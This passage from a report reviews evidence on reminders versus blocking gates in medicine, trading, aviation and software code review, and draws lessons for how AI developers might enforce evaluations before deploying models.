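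Even so, while receiving reminders, the average practice did fewer than half of the recommended tests, and 16% of the first group and 19% of the second did none. The reminder mentioned a possible financial penalty, but the researchers doubt that doctors took this seriously, since most probably knew that the region had never imposed one.

Kousgaard and colleagues suggest that the effect was unusually large because a split test is a simple procedure and reminders of this kind were new to Danish practices. The low number of reminders may also have helped. The laboratory sent only 529, or about two per practice over four months, so staff had little reason to tire of them.

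However, the laboratory sent a reminder only if a practice had missed both types of test in the previous month. A practice that checked its haemoglobin measurements every month but never checked glucose would have received no reminders, although it was doing only half of what the guidelines recommended. An AI developer could avoid this problem by tracking each required evaluation separately.

The table also shows that the second group doubled its testing before it received any reminders. During 2010 the laboratory had made split tests easier to order by computer and had promoted them in newsletters and during its yearly visits to practices. The trial can't separate the effects of these changes from one another or from any general trend. But the changes may have increased testing about as much as the reminders did, which is a good argument for making a check easier to run as well as reminding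 people about it.

After their reminders ended, both groups still did far more tests than at the start. Some practices may have made the test part of their routine, but the follow-up was too short to show whether the habit would last for years.

The researchers counted the checks that practices did but had no data on whether the equipment became more accurate. The trial is therefore good evidence that reminders get more checks done, but it can't show how many wrong results the extra checks prevented.

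A companion trial tested whether the reminders had to be electronic. HealthDay's *Reminders improve practices' quality-assurance testing* (2015) reports that Siersma and colleagues randomly assigned 213 other practices to receive computer reminders or letters about split tests for a blood-clotting measurement. According to *The effectiveness of computer reminders versus postal reminders*, practices with computer reminders did an average of 2.54 out of four tests, and those with letters did 2.44. Testing had increased severalfold in both groups. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the message probably mattered more than how it was delivered.

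### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The surgical team confirms them aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, any allergies, whether the patient has received antibiotics in the past hour, and whether all the sponges and needles are accounted for.

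*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. It compares 3,733 patients who had surgery before the change with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist.

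The researchers also recorded whether staff carried out six safety steps. Staff did all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist was introduced and for 56.7% afterwards. So even in a closely supervised study, staff still missed at least one step for more than four in ten patients.

Results from individual hospitals make it harder to explain how the checklist worked. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% while the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%. Better use of antibiotics could well account for much of the drop in complications. At another hospital, staff were already doing all six steps for 94% of patients and this rate did not change, yet complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The cause may have been something the researchers didn't measure, such as better team communication, or it may have had nothing to do with the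 checklist.

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. A much larger study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), compared three-month periods before and after 101 hospitals introduced one, covering more than 215,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

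In Ontario, the estimated odds of death were 9% lower after hospitals introduced the checklist, and the data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This range rules out the near-halving of deaths in the first study, but the checklist may still have had a smaller benefit.

### Why the two results differ

Ontario's hospitals may have had less room for improvement. Their death rate before the checklist was about half the rate in the earlier study, and about 60% of the procedures didn't require a hospital stay. In the earlier study, too, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in high-income countries was not statistically significant. But complications at those four hospitals did fall significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%. And Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths even among Ontario's emergency patients, who were at much higher risk.

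The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so anything else that changed at the eight hospitals could have affected the results. Staff may have worked more carefully because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the results did not depend on whether an observer was in the operating room, but this is only partly reassuring because staff knew about the study either way. Urbach and colleagues add that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. Their own study also compared periods before and after the checklist, but it included nearly every surgical hospital in the province, so selective publication can't explain its result.

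A third possibility is that the benefit came from the preparation that accompanied the checklist. Each hospital in the first study had a local leader, support from its management, training materials and a visit from the main researchers. Ontario didn't require formal team training. Nearly all its hospitals reported an educational programme or other special effort, but these may have varied greatly in quality.

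Finally, many of Ontario's surgical teams may not have used the checklist properly. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but they often relied on an operating-room nurse to decide whether the team had completed it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health's editorial on the study, and its headline states the main doubt about these figures.

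Urbach and colleagues contrast Ontario's rates of checklist use, which were close to 100%, with a hospital in the Netherlands where staff fully completed the checklist for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a hospital can count a checklist as used even if the team skipped some items. They also come from different places, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many of Ontario's records were wrong. But the contrast suggests that many checks can be incomplete even when the reported rate is close to 100%.

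At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete and did not fall for the others. Much of this difference probably reflects which patients got a full checklist rather than the effect of completing it. For example, a team may skip items when a patient is bleeding heavily, and such a patient is already more likely to die.

We can't tell from the available data how much each explanation contributed. The doubt about whether the checklists were really completed is the most relevant to software gates, because a gate that relied on the hospitals' own reports would have let nearly every operation in Ontario proceed. Requiring evidence for individual items, such as the recorded time of the antibiotic dose, would make careless checks easier to detect. An AI developer could similarly require the full output of an evaluation instead of a statement that someone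 had run it.

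## What changes when a warning becomes a block?

Clinicians can ignore an ordinary on-screen prompt, which is probably one reason prompts improve care by only a few percentage points. A block takes that option away. In hospitals and trading firms, blocks have had far more effect than warnings. But they have also stopped people who were right to go ahead, and some of those people found ways around the blocks.

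### Two trials with warfarin

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and several common medicines make it more likely to cause dangerous bleeding. In two randomised trials published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used these combinations to test how strict an alert must be before prescribers act on it.

The first, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested alerts about warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers. One group of clinicians saw a standard commercial alert that they could pass without responding, and the other saw a customised alert that required a response before they could continue. Clinicians dropped the order after 28% of the standard alerts and 25% of the customised ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Requiring a response therefore showed no benefit, which fits the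 weak evidence on this feature in Kwan and colleagues' review.

The second trial used a much stricter alert, for warfarin combined with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop", but it was still a gate that clinicians could override.

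Clinicians gave up the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the block, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

Published accounts differ on what the control group received. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on a US government patient safety website, calls it a "less stringent warning". Penn Medicine describes it as the hospitals' normal practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. Penn Medicine's account is probably right, because it comes from the institution that ran the trial. If so, the trial compared a block with a pharmacist's intervention and doesn't show how a block compares with an ordinary pop-up. The researchers also counted only what clinicians did in the first ten minutes, so they may have missed changes made after a later conversation with a pharmacist.

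The university's ethics board stopped this trial, mentioned earlier, after about six months because of treatment delays. Two patients had waited for warfarin that they needed urgently and two for the antibiotic, but none of them came to harm. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the block would so obviously work that giving other patients the usual pharmacist intervention would be unethical.

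If clinicians in the blocked group had behaved like the control group, they would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111. By this rough estimate, the block stopped about 85 orders, or roughly 21 for each known delay. Whether that justified the delays depends on how many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but the trial mainly measured what clinicians ordered. The hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons.

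Few other studies compare the two approaches directly. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers et al., 2018) found that hard stops did better than soft ones in three of four comparisons, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hard stop. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on. By that definition, the customised alert in Strom's first trial was a hard stop, but it had no benefit. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves the term for alerts that prevent the user from going ahead, either entirely or until they take a significant step such as consulting a pharmacist. A hospital that adds a compulsory "OK" button because it has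 read that hard stops work may therefore be adopting the kind of alert that didn't work in Strom's trial.

### How nurses get past the scanner

Many hospitals require nurses to scan the bar codes on a medicine's package and the patient's wristband before giving the medicine. The software then checks that it is the right medicine for the patient, in the right dose and at the right time.

Koppel and colleagues documented 15 ways nurses got round this check, according to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*. In one, staff stuck copies of patients' bar codes to the computer carts. In another, they scanned medicines for several patients in advance, then carried them all on one cart.

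These workarounds produce false passes that are hard to notice. Suppose a nurse scans the copy on the cart while standing beside the wrong patient. The medicine matches the code, so the software approves it and records a completed check. That entry is identical to one from a proper scan, so a high scanning rate is as weak a form of evidence as Ontario's checklist figures were.

Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 causes, and *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and similar research, describes several practical ones. Some medicines and wristbands lacked a working bar code, equipment or network connections were not always available, and the extra steps could slow nurses down, so it would be a mistake to blame laziness. If a wristband won't scan, the patient still needs the medicine, so the nurse has to find another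 way to give it. A workaround that starts as a response to a false block can then become a habit, because it is also quicker when the scanner works.

People can also avoid a requirement by changing what it applies to. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, includes a study of nurses who avoided a duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. Similarly, if minor updates did not require an evaluation, an AI developer's staff could skip it by calling a new model a minor update.

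### The $444 billion order

Trading firms use both warnings and blocks to catch mistaken orders. They call an overridable gate a soft block and a hard gate a hard block. An error at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022 is unusually informative because a single order triggered hundreds of both. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated the error.

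According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order system let traders enter a basket's size in dollars or in units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader did check the size. A field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't look at them.

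At 08:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 hard blocks and 646 soft warnings among them. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and chose to override them without reading the whole list. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, concerned the size of the whole basket, which was far above a $100 million limit. Because of the missing price data, it showed only a message that the total could not be found.

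The hard blocks cancelled every individual order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. A second pop-up then asked the trader to confirm the remaining orders. Unlike the first, it showed their total value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | not stated | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
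| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on after the trader dismissed both pop-ups | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

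The regulators rounded these values, so they don't add up exactly.

The trader did not withdraw any orders in response to the two pop-ups. Automatic controls cancelled, rejected or suspended orders worth $418 billion, or about 94% of the basket. This is only one incident, but it comes close to a direct comparison because the same mistake by the same person triggered both kinds of control.

The actual sales stayed at $1.4 billion partly because of the controls and partly because the trading software was spreading the orders over the whole day. This gave the trader time to notice an unexpected position in another system at 09:07 and cancel the basket at 09:10. By then a broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

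A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 the limit stood at $4 billion. The London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order in the basket. London's $2 billion limit on individual orders was much less useful, since it was 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to sell. Within two weeks, Citigroup had added the $4 billion limit in London and cut the limit on individual orders to $250 million.

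### Why the warnings failed and the limits drifted

The regulators don't say exactly why the trader ignored the pop-up, but alert fatigue is a plausible explanation. The PRA describes an incident on the same desk in November 2020, when a trader closed a warning about price limits and only later realised that it pointed to a real problem. That trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data. Earlier that year, internal auditors had found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate, so Citigroup had little chance of learning that the warnings had stopped working.

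Warnings to other staff did no better. The trading system sent 284 alerts about unusually large orders to a monitoring desk. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the person covering escalated none of them. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had fixed it, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

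Citigroup's blocks had weaknesses too. One control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error. The increase was reasonable at the time, because a 5% threshold would probably have caused many false blocks. But in 2022, a 5% threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

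In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that company policy required. They didn't know they needed approval. At least 31 of the changes raised the limit. A hard block gives little protection if the people it is meant to stop can change its threshold.

A control can also be switched off by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off a check that duplicated an earlier one, and a software bug disabled the control against repeated orders as well. That May, the system sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share, and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The monitoring teams had received no alert because the disabled control was the one that should have produced it.

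### Knight Capital and the Market Access Rule

Ten years before Citigroup's error, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in one morning because it had no effective block at the point where orders left the firm, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, customers' orders activated the old program, which kept sending orders to the market even after it had bought or sold everything the customers wanted. It turned 212 orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

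Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated e-mail warnings that named the old program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Knight's unwanted shares also accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but the firm had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people to notice a problem and didn't display the limits. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old program on those as well.

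Most of Knight's blocks applied before orders reached these servers, so they could catch a customer's mistake but not one that the servers created. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server.

US law already required Knight to have better controls. The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010 and explained its reasons in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. Some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges without any checks, and by one estimate such orders made up 38% of US share trading. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second could place $720 million of orders in two minutes, so a person who had to notice an alert and respond would be too slow. It decided that effective financial controls had to be automated and work before the trade.

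The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, exceed suitable limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

While the SEC was drafting the rule, firms worried that it would block legitimate orders, because a customer may want two orders that look like duplicates. The SEC kept the requirement but let brokers set their own limits, provided these were reasonable for the customer. For example, a broker can allow more similar orders from a high-speed trading firm, which may send many on purpose, than from a private investor.

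This flexibility reduces false blocks, but it also lets a firm appear to comply when its limits don't work. When Knight first assessed its compliance, it listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not ask what would happen if the order servers malfunctioned. Its chief executive signed the annual certification in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule.

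Problems of this kind have continued. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the organisation that oversees US brokers, describes firms that set unreasonable limits or left certain types of order out of their checks. It doesn't say how common these failings are. It recommends that staff record why they released an order that a soft block had stopped, and that a supervisor separately review those reasons. It also recommends that firms regularly test whether their hard blocks trigger.

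### A take-off warning that stayed silent

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 airliner crashed just after take-off from Madrid. Defense Daily reports that 154 of the 172 people on board died. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed.

Two protections should have caught this. The pilots had checklists that covered the flaps and slats, and the aircraft had a system to warn them if they tried to take off with the wrong settings.

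According to the official investigators' findings, listed by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the pilots didn't set the flaps and slats after starting the engines, and they didn't check the lever or the indicator lights at that point. They skipped another check while taxiing. Just before take-off they went through a final list that included the flaps, but the investigators found that they didn't really check what the instruments showed. Lacagnina (2012) adds that the pilots had already abandoned one take-off because of a faulty temperature reading and returned for repairs, which delayed the flight by about an hour.

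The flaps and slats were on the checklists several times, but the same two pilots were responsible for every check. Like AI evaluations that share a weakness, these checks could all fail for the same reason, such as haste or distraction.

The warning system was meant to provide independent protection, but it didn't sound. According to *MD82, Madrid Barajas Spain, 2008*, the investigators could not reliably establish why. A different warning, that the aircraft was about to lose lift, didn't sound until four seconds after takeoff. The pilots didn't realise that the wing settings were the cause, and the aircraft hit the ground ten seconds later.

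A warning system that fails silently is dangerous because pilots also hear nothing when everything is in order. In software gate terms, the system failed open. A gate that failed closed would have kept the aircraft on the ground until somebody repaired the fault. But an automatic block on take-off could cause a crash if it wrongly cut engine power at high speed. A warning may therefore be the better choice in this case, as long as pilots can be confident that it works. The FAA's *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures (SOP)*, an alert that the US aviation regulator issued after the crash, stressed the need for procedures to ensure that the warning system operates properly.

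Blocks need testing for the same reason. Citigroup's disabled control produced no alerts for months, and staff could not have told from the lack of alerts whether it was switched off or had nothing to stop. Staff can test a gate by sending it something it should refuse, such as a model with no evaluation result.

### When a block is worth its cost

The evidence that blocks change behaviour more than warnings comes mainly from one randomised trial, a small review and one very large trading error. Their results are consistent, but they don't show how much better blocks are in general. The trading cases became public because something went wrong. No regulator publishes how many mistaken orders hard blocks stop on ordinary days, or how many good orders they stop by mistake.

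Blocks also change who is harmed by an error. If a doctor ignores a correct warning about warfarin, the patient can bleed. If the software blocks the order, patients who need both drugs are harmed by the wait. With the bar-code scanners, nurses had to deal with the false blocks, and their workarounds passed some of the risk back to patients.

How serious this drawback is depends largely on how well a rule can separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones. Citigroup's $4 billion limit does this well, because a desk that means to sell $58 million of shares will rarely have a good reason to exceed it. The rule about warfarin and the antibiotic does it less well, because some patients need both.

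AI developers' checks vary in the same way. A rule that blocks deployment until a model has a result from the required evaluation is more like the basket limit, since software can easily tell whether the result exists and there are few good reasons to go ahead without it. A rule that blocks any model that scores above a set level on a dangerous-capability test is more like the warfarin rule, because some of the models it stops may be safe enough to use.

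## How well have prompts and gates worked in software engineering?

Large software companies such as Meta record almost everything that happens to a change in their code, including who reviewed it, for how long and what they wrote. This lets them test prompts and gates on thousands of changes at once. Randomised trials at Microsoft and Meta show that reminders get overdue code reviews finished sooner, and another trial at Meta suggests that a gate that engineers can override makes them somewhat more careful with risky changes. None of these trials measured whether fewer faults reached users.

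### Reminders about overdue reviews

A pull request can wait for days because a reviewer has forgotten about it or its author hasn't dealt with the reviewer's comments. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) tested a Microsoft tool that reminds whichever of them is causing the delay.

When an engineer opens a pull request, the tool predicts how long the request should take to close. If it is still open after that time, the tool looks for recent comments or edits, and waits at least a day if it finds any. It then identifies who needs to act next, which would be the author if, for example, a reviewer's comment is unresolved. It posts a single comment addressed to that person, who also gets an e-mail.

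The researchers ran the trial for nine months in 147 of Microsoft's code repositories. They randomly assigned each of 12,356 overdue pull requests to get no reminder, a basic reminder that relied only on the predicted time, or a reminder from the full version of the tool.

| Reminder | Pull requests | Average time from opening to closing | Reminders that developers marked "resolved" |
|---|---|---|---|
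| None | 3,856 | 197.2 hours | not applicable |
| Basic | 4,117 | 112.6 hours | 44% |
| Full | 4,383 | 77.7 hours | 73% |

Developers could mark a reminder as "resolved" or "won't fix", and the researchers counted "resolved" as approval. This may overstate approval, because some people probably click "resolved" just to clear a comment. But the difference between the two versions is large, and complaints about the basic version help to explain it. One author replied that the reviewer was the person holding up the work. Another had dealt with the reviewer's comments only the day before.

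In the Catalan trial of clinical pop-ups, changing how the reminder looked made little difference. At Microsoft, sending the reminder to the right person at a better moment cut the average time pull requests took by a further 31%. Predicting how long each pull request would take may matter less, since the predictions were wrong by 32.6 hours on average, hardly better than the 36.4 hours from assuming every pull request takes the average time. A simple fixed deadline might work almost as well, but the Microsoft trial didn't include one.

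Pull requests also count as closed if the author abandons them, so a shorter time doesn't always mean someone finished the review. The trial may also overstate the benefit to a whole team. The tool doesn't reduce the work in a review, so a reviewer who responds to a reminder has to put off something else. Sometimes that was probably a pull request in the group without reminders, which would have made that group slower.

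In a later revision of the paper, Maddila and colleagues add results from 8,000 repositories, where the tool sent reminders about 210,000 pull requests during 2021. Developers closed 84% of these within a week of the reminder, compared with 82% in the trial. There was no comparison group this time, so nobody can tell how many they would have closed that quickly without a reminder.

*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports a trial with more than 30,000 engineers at Meta. If nobody had acted on a code change for 24 hours, a program called NudgeBot messaged the reviewers most likely to respond. The researchers randomly assigned clusters of engineers instead of individual changes, which made it less likely that reminders in one group slowed down the other. Time spent waiting for review fell by 6.8%, which was only just statistically significant, and the time before a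 reviewer first responded fell by 9.9%. Meta (2022) adds that the share of changes waiting more than three days fell by 12%.

Much of the gap between Microsoft's 61% and Meta's 6.8% probably comes from what each company counted. Microsoft averaged only overdue pull requests, while Meta averaged all changes, most of which reviewers handled within a day without any reminder.

Meta requires a review of every change, so NudgeBot affected when reviews happened, whereas the clinical trials measured whether patients received the recommended care at all. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is a model held at a gate until someone runs an evaluation. A reminder could shorten the wait, which might also reduce the temptation to override the gate.

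### Did faster reviews become worse reviews?

A reviewer can respond to a reminder by approving the change without reading it. Meta checked for this in its trial by measuring "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, and found no significant difference. This suggests that the reminders did not increase rubber-stamping, but a reviewer can spend just as long looking at code and still miss the fault.

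Maddila and colleagues measured speed and left review quality to future work. They point out that people might rush when a tool reminds them, or might review better because they return to the code while they still remember it.

Meta also tried to make reviewing easier. After an engineer finishes a review, its Next Reviewable Diff feature offers another that the engineer is likely to want to do. The company says review actions, such as comments and approvals, rose by 17% after launch. It also says engineers who use the feature perform 44% more review actions than the average reviewer, but this is weak evidence for the feature, since keen reviewers may be more likely to use it. Neither figure measures whether the approvals were right.

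Such counts are hard to interpret. *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021) examined 1,194 open-source projects before and after they adopted bots that comment on pull requests. After adoption, the projects merged more pull requests, and contributors and maintainers communicated less. The bots may have dealt with routine problems that people used to discuss, or people may have reviewed the pull requests less closely. Projects also chose when to adopt a bot, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

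### The moment when a warning appears

Companies also use static analysis, in which a program looks for mistakes in code without running it. Facebook first ran its analyser, Infer, every night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. Facebook then ran Infer on each change when a developer submitted it for review, and posted the warnings as comments on the code. Developers fixed more than 70% of these issues, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same. Facebook had earlier reported that developers fixed about 80%.

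Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A warning about old code makes them stop working on their current problem and recall a different one, whereas during a review they are already thinking about the code. A nightly list also often reaches the wrong person, because whoever wrote the faulty code may have moved to another team or left the company.

These explanations are plausible, but this is one company's before-and-after account, starting from a very small number of issues. The move also changed which mistakes developers saw. The nightly run covered all the code, including old mistakes that hadn't caused obvious trouble, while during review Infer reported only the mistakes that the new change introduced.

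*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of Google developers. They considered 74% of issues to be real problems when the issues appeared while they were still building the program, but only 21% when the same kinds of issue were found in code the company had already accepted. The researchers attribute the difference to testing and review, which have usually caught the worst mistakes by then. Some of Infer's improvement may therefore have come from reporting more important mistakes, and the rest from reporting them at a better time.

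Google had a similar experience with late warnings. In 2006 it started running an analyser called FindBugs every night and listing the results on a dashboard, which few engineers used. In May 2009 it set aside a week for the warnings, and hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of them. They filed bug reports for 1,746 warnings but fixed only 640. Many of the warnings were correct, but engineers didn't think the bugs were worth fixing.

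An AI developer could apply this by attaching an evaluation result to the deployment request instead of listing it on a page that nobody has to open. Matching Infer's speed would be harder. Infer takes about 15 minutes on a typical change, so its comments arrive while the author is still working on the code. An evaluation that takes several days will often finish after the team has moved on, unless a gate holds the deployment until then.

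### How many false alarms engineers will tolerate

Google's third attempt with FindBugs shows that giving developers warnings at the right time isn't enough. The company posted the warnings as comments during code review, as Facebook later did with Infer, but stopped in 2011 when it replaced its review software. According to Sadowski and colleagues, false alarms had made developers lose trust in the tool. Developers could also choose which warnings to see, so an author and a reviewer might see different warnings for the same code.

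*Tricorder* (2015) describes Google's next system, which runs many analysers on each change and posts their warnings during review. An analyser is included only if developers consider at least 90% of its warnings to be real issues. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action on it. A correct warning that the developer doesn't understand therefore counts against the analyser, while a mistaken warning that leads someone to improve the code does not.

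Sadowski and colleagues admit that one of them originally chose the 10% limit on false positives "somewhat arbitrarily", but they say that it has kept developers satisfied and that other companies use similar limits. Because the figure comes from experience, an AI developer has no particular reason to copy it exactly.

Every warning has a "Not useful" link, which lets developers report a problem with it. For one analyser, 75% of the reports came from people who had misread the message, and Google dealt with them by rewriting the text or linking to an explanation. Google can also switch off an analyser if it annoys developers or if nobody fixes its bugs. *Tricorder* says that this threat and pride in their work make the people who write analysers highly motivated to fix them. This is Google's own impression, but the arrangement is sensible because it makes the author of a bad warning responsible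 for it, whereas most bad prompts cause problems only for the people who receive them.

Google also removed personal settings, which had let developers hide warnings. An analyser meant for C++ code had also been checking files in another language, Objective-C. Objective-C developers had hidden all its warnings, so the analyser's owners didn't hear about the fault. Once developers could no longer hide warnings, they reported the problem and Google fixed it. Teams can still change some settings for a whole project.

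An analyser that reports only near-certain faults will raise few false alarms and be popular, but it may miss dangerous faults. For security and privacy, Facebook accepts more false alarms and sends the warnings to an on-call security engineer, who decides whether to raise them with the code's author. By the company's own measurement, its security analyser Zoncolan detects 43.3% of severe security bugs, more than either manual reviews or reports from outsiders. This detection rate is more relevant to harm than a fix rate, because it is based on the serious faults the tool missed as well as those it found.

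Even accurate warnings compete for an engineer's attention. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) says that an engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and that a very important warning can get lost among minor ones. An AI safety team that adds a reminder should therefore check what else the engineer receives.

### Turning a warning into a block

Google's engineers ignored warnings from the compiler, the program that turns their code into software. The company's C++ team therefore made new checks produce errors, which stop the software from being built until a developer fixes the mistake.

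Before turning on a new error, the team at Google searched all of the company's code for existing examples and fixed them. This order is worth copying, because the new check would otherwise have blocked many engineers over mistakes that other people had made years earlier. For a similar set of checks on Java code, a tool wrote the fixes, divided them into small changes and sent each one to the team that owned the code. In a survey of developers who received such fixes, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively.

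Google set a higher standard for errors, which block code, than for warnings shown in review. An error must be easy to understand and fix, must concern correctness rather than style, and must never block correct code. Many serious problems don't qualify, because no program can detect them reliably or because fixing every existing instance would take too much work. Google's blocks therefore cover the mistakes that software can identify most clearly, which are not necessarily the most harmful.

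Sadowski and colleagues don't give figures for how much more often developers fixed errors than warnings. A randomised trial at Meta, published in 2026, provides better evidence on gates. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues studied the 5% of changes that an AI model had rated most likely to cause a failure after release. They say they know of no earlier industry study that rigorously tested whether this kind of extra review improves results.

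The trial lasted five weeks and covered 15,794 risky changes. About half went through normal review. For the others, Meta's software assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience. If the author tried to merge the change without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, a message stopped the merge. The author could clear the block by getting the approval, adding a plan to reverse the change safely, or rewriting the code until its risk score fell below the threshold. The author could also override the block by giving a short reason.

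| Measure | Relative change with the gate and extra reviewer |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version scored below the risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Changes abandoned | +13.1% |
| Comments from reviewers | +6.2% |
| Versions of each change | +4.9% |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the code | +1.0% |
| Changes rejected by reviewers | no significant difference |
| Time from first publishing the change to completion | +0.45% |

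These are relative increases, so the effects are smaller than they may appear. If 20% of risky changes normally ended up below the threshold (an invented figure), a 9.6% increase would bring this to about 22%. Most changes that stayed risky without the gate would stay risky with it. But the delay was very small, so even a modest benefit could be worth having.

It is uncertain whether the code became safer. The main measure of risk came from the same AI model that triggered the gate, and the code's authors had a reason to lower the score because a lower score spared them the extra approval. Some will have removed a real danger, but others may have changed the code in ways that affected the score and not the risk. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure actual failures and plan to look at longer-term results. An AI company would have the same problem if it judged a gate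 by whether models passed the gate's own evaluation more often.

The trial also tested the extra reviewer and the block together, so either one may have produced most of the benefit. The researchers report that few authors used the override but give no number. Some engineers probably had changes in both groups, and if the gate made them more careful in general, the trial would underestimate its effect.

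A second trial, with 5,372 changes over two weeks, kept the gate and improved the choice of reviewer. The recommended reviewers made 9.9% more comments and approved 7.8% more changes. But the share of changes that ended below the threshold on Meta's own risk score didn't differ significantly.

### Tests closer to AI safety checks

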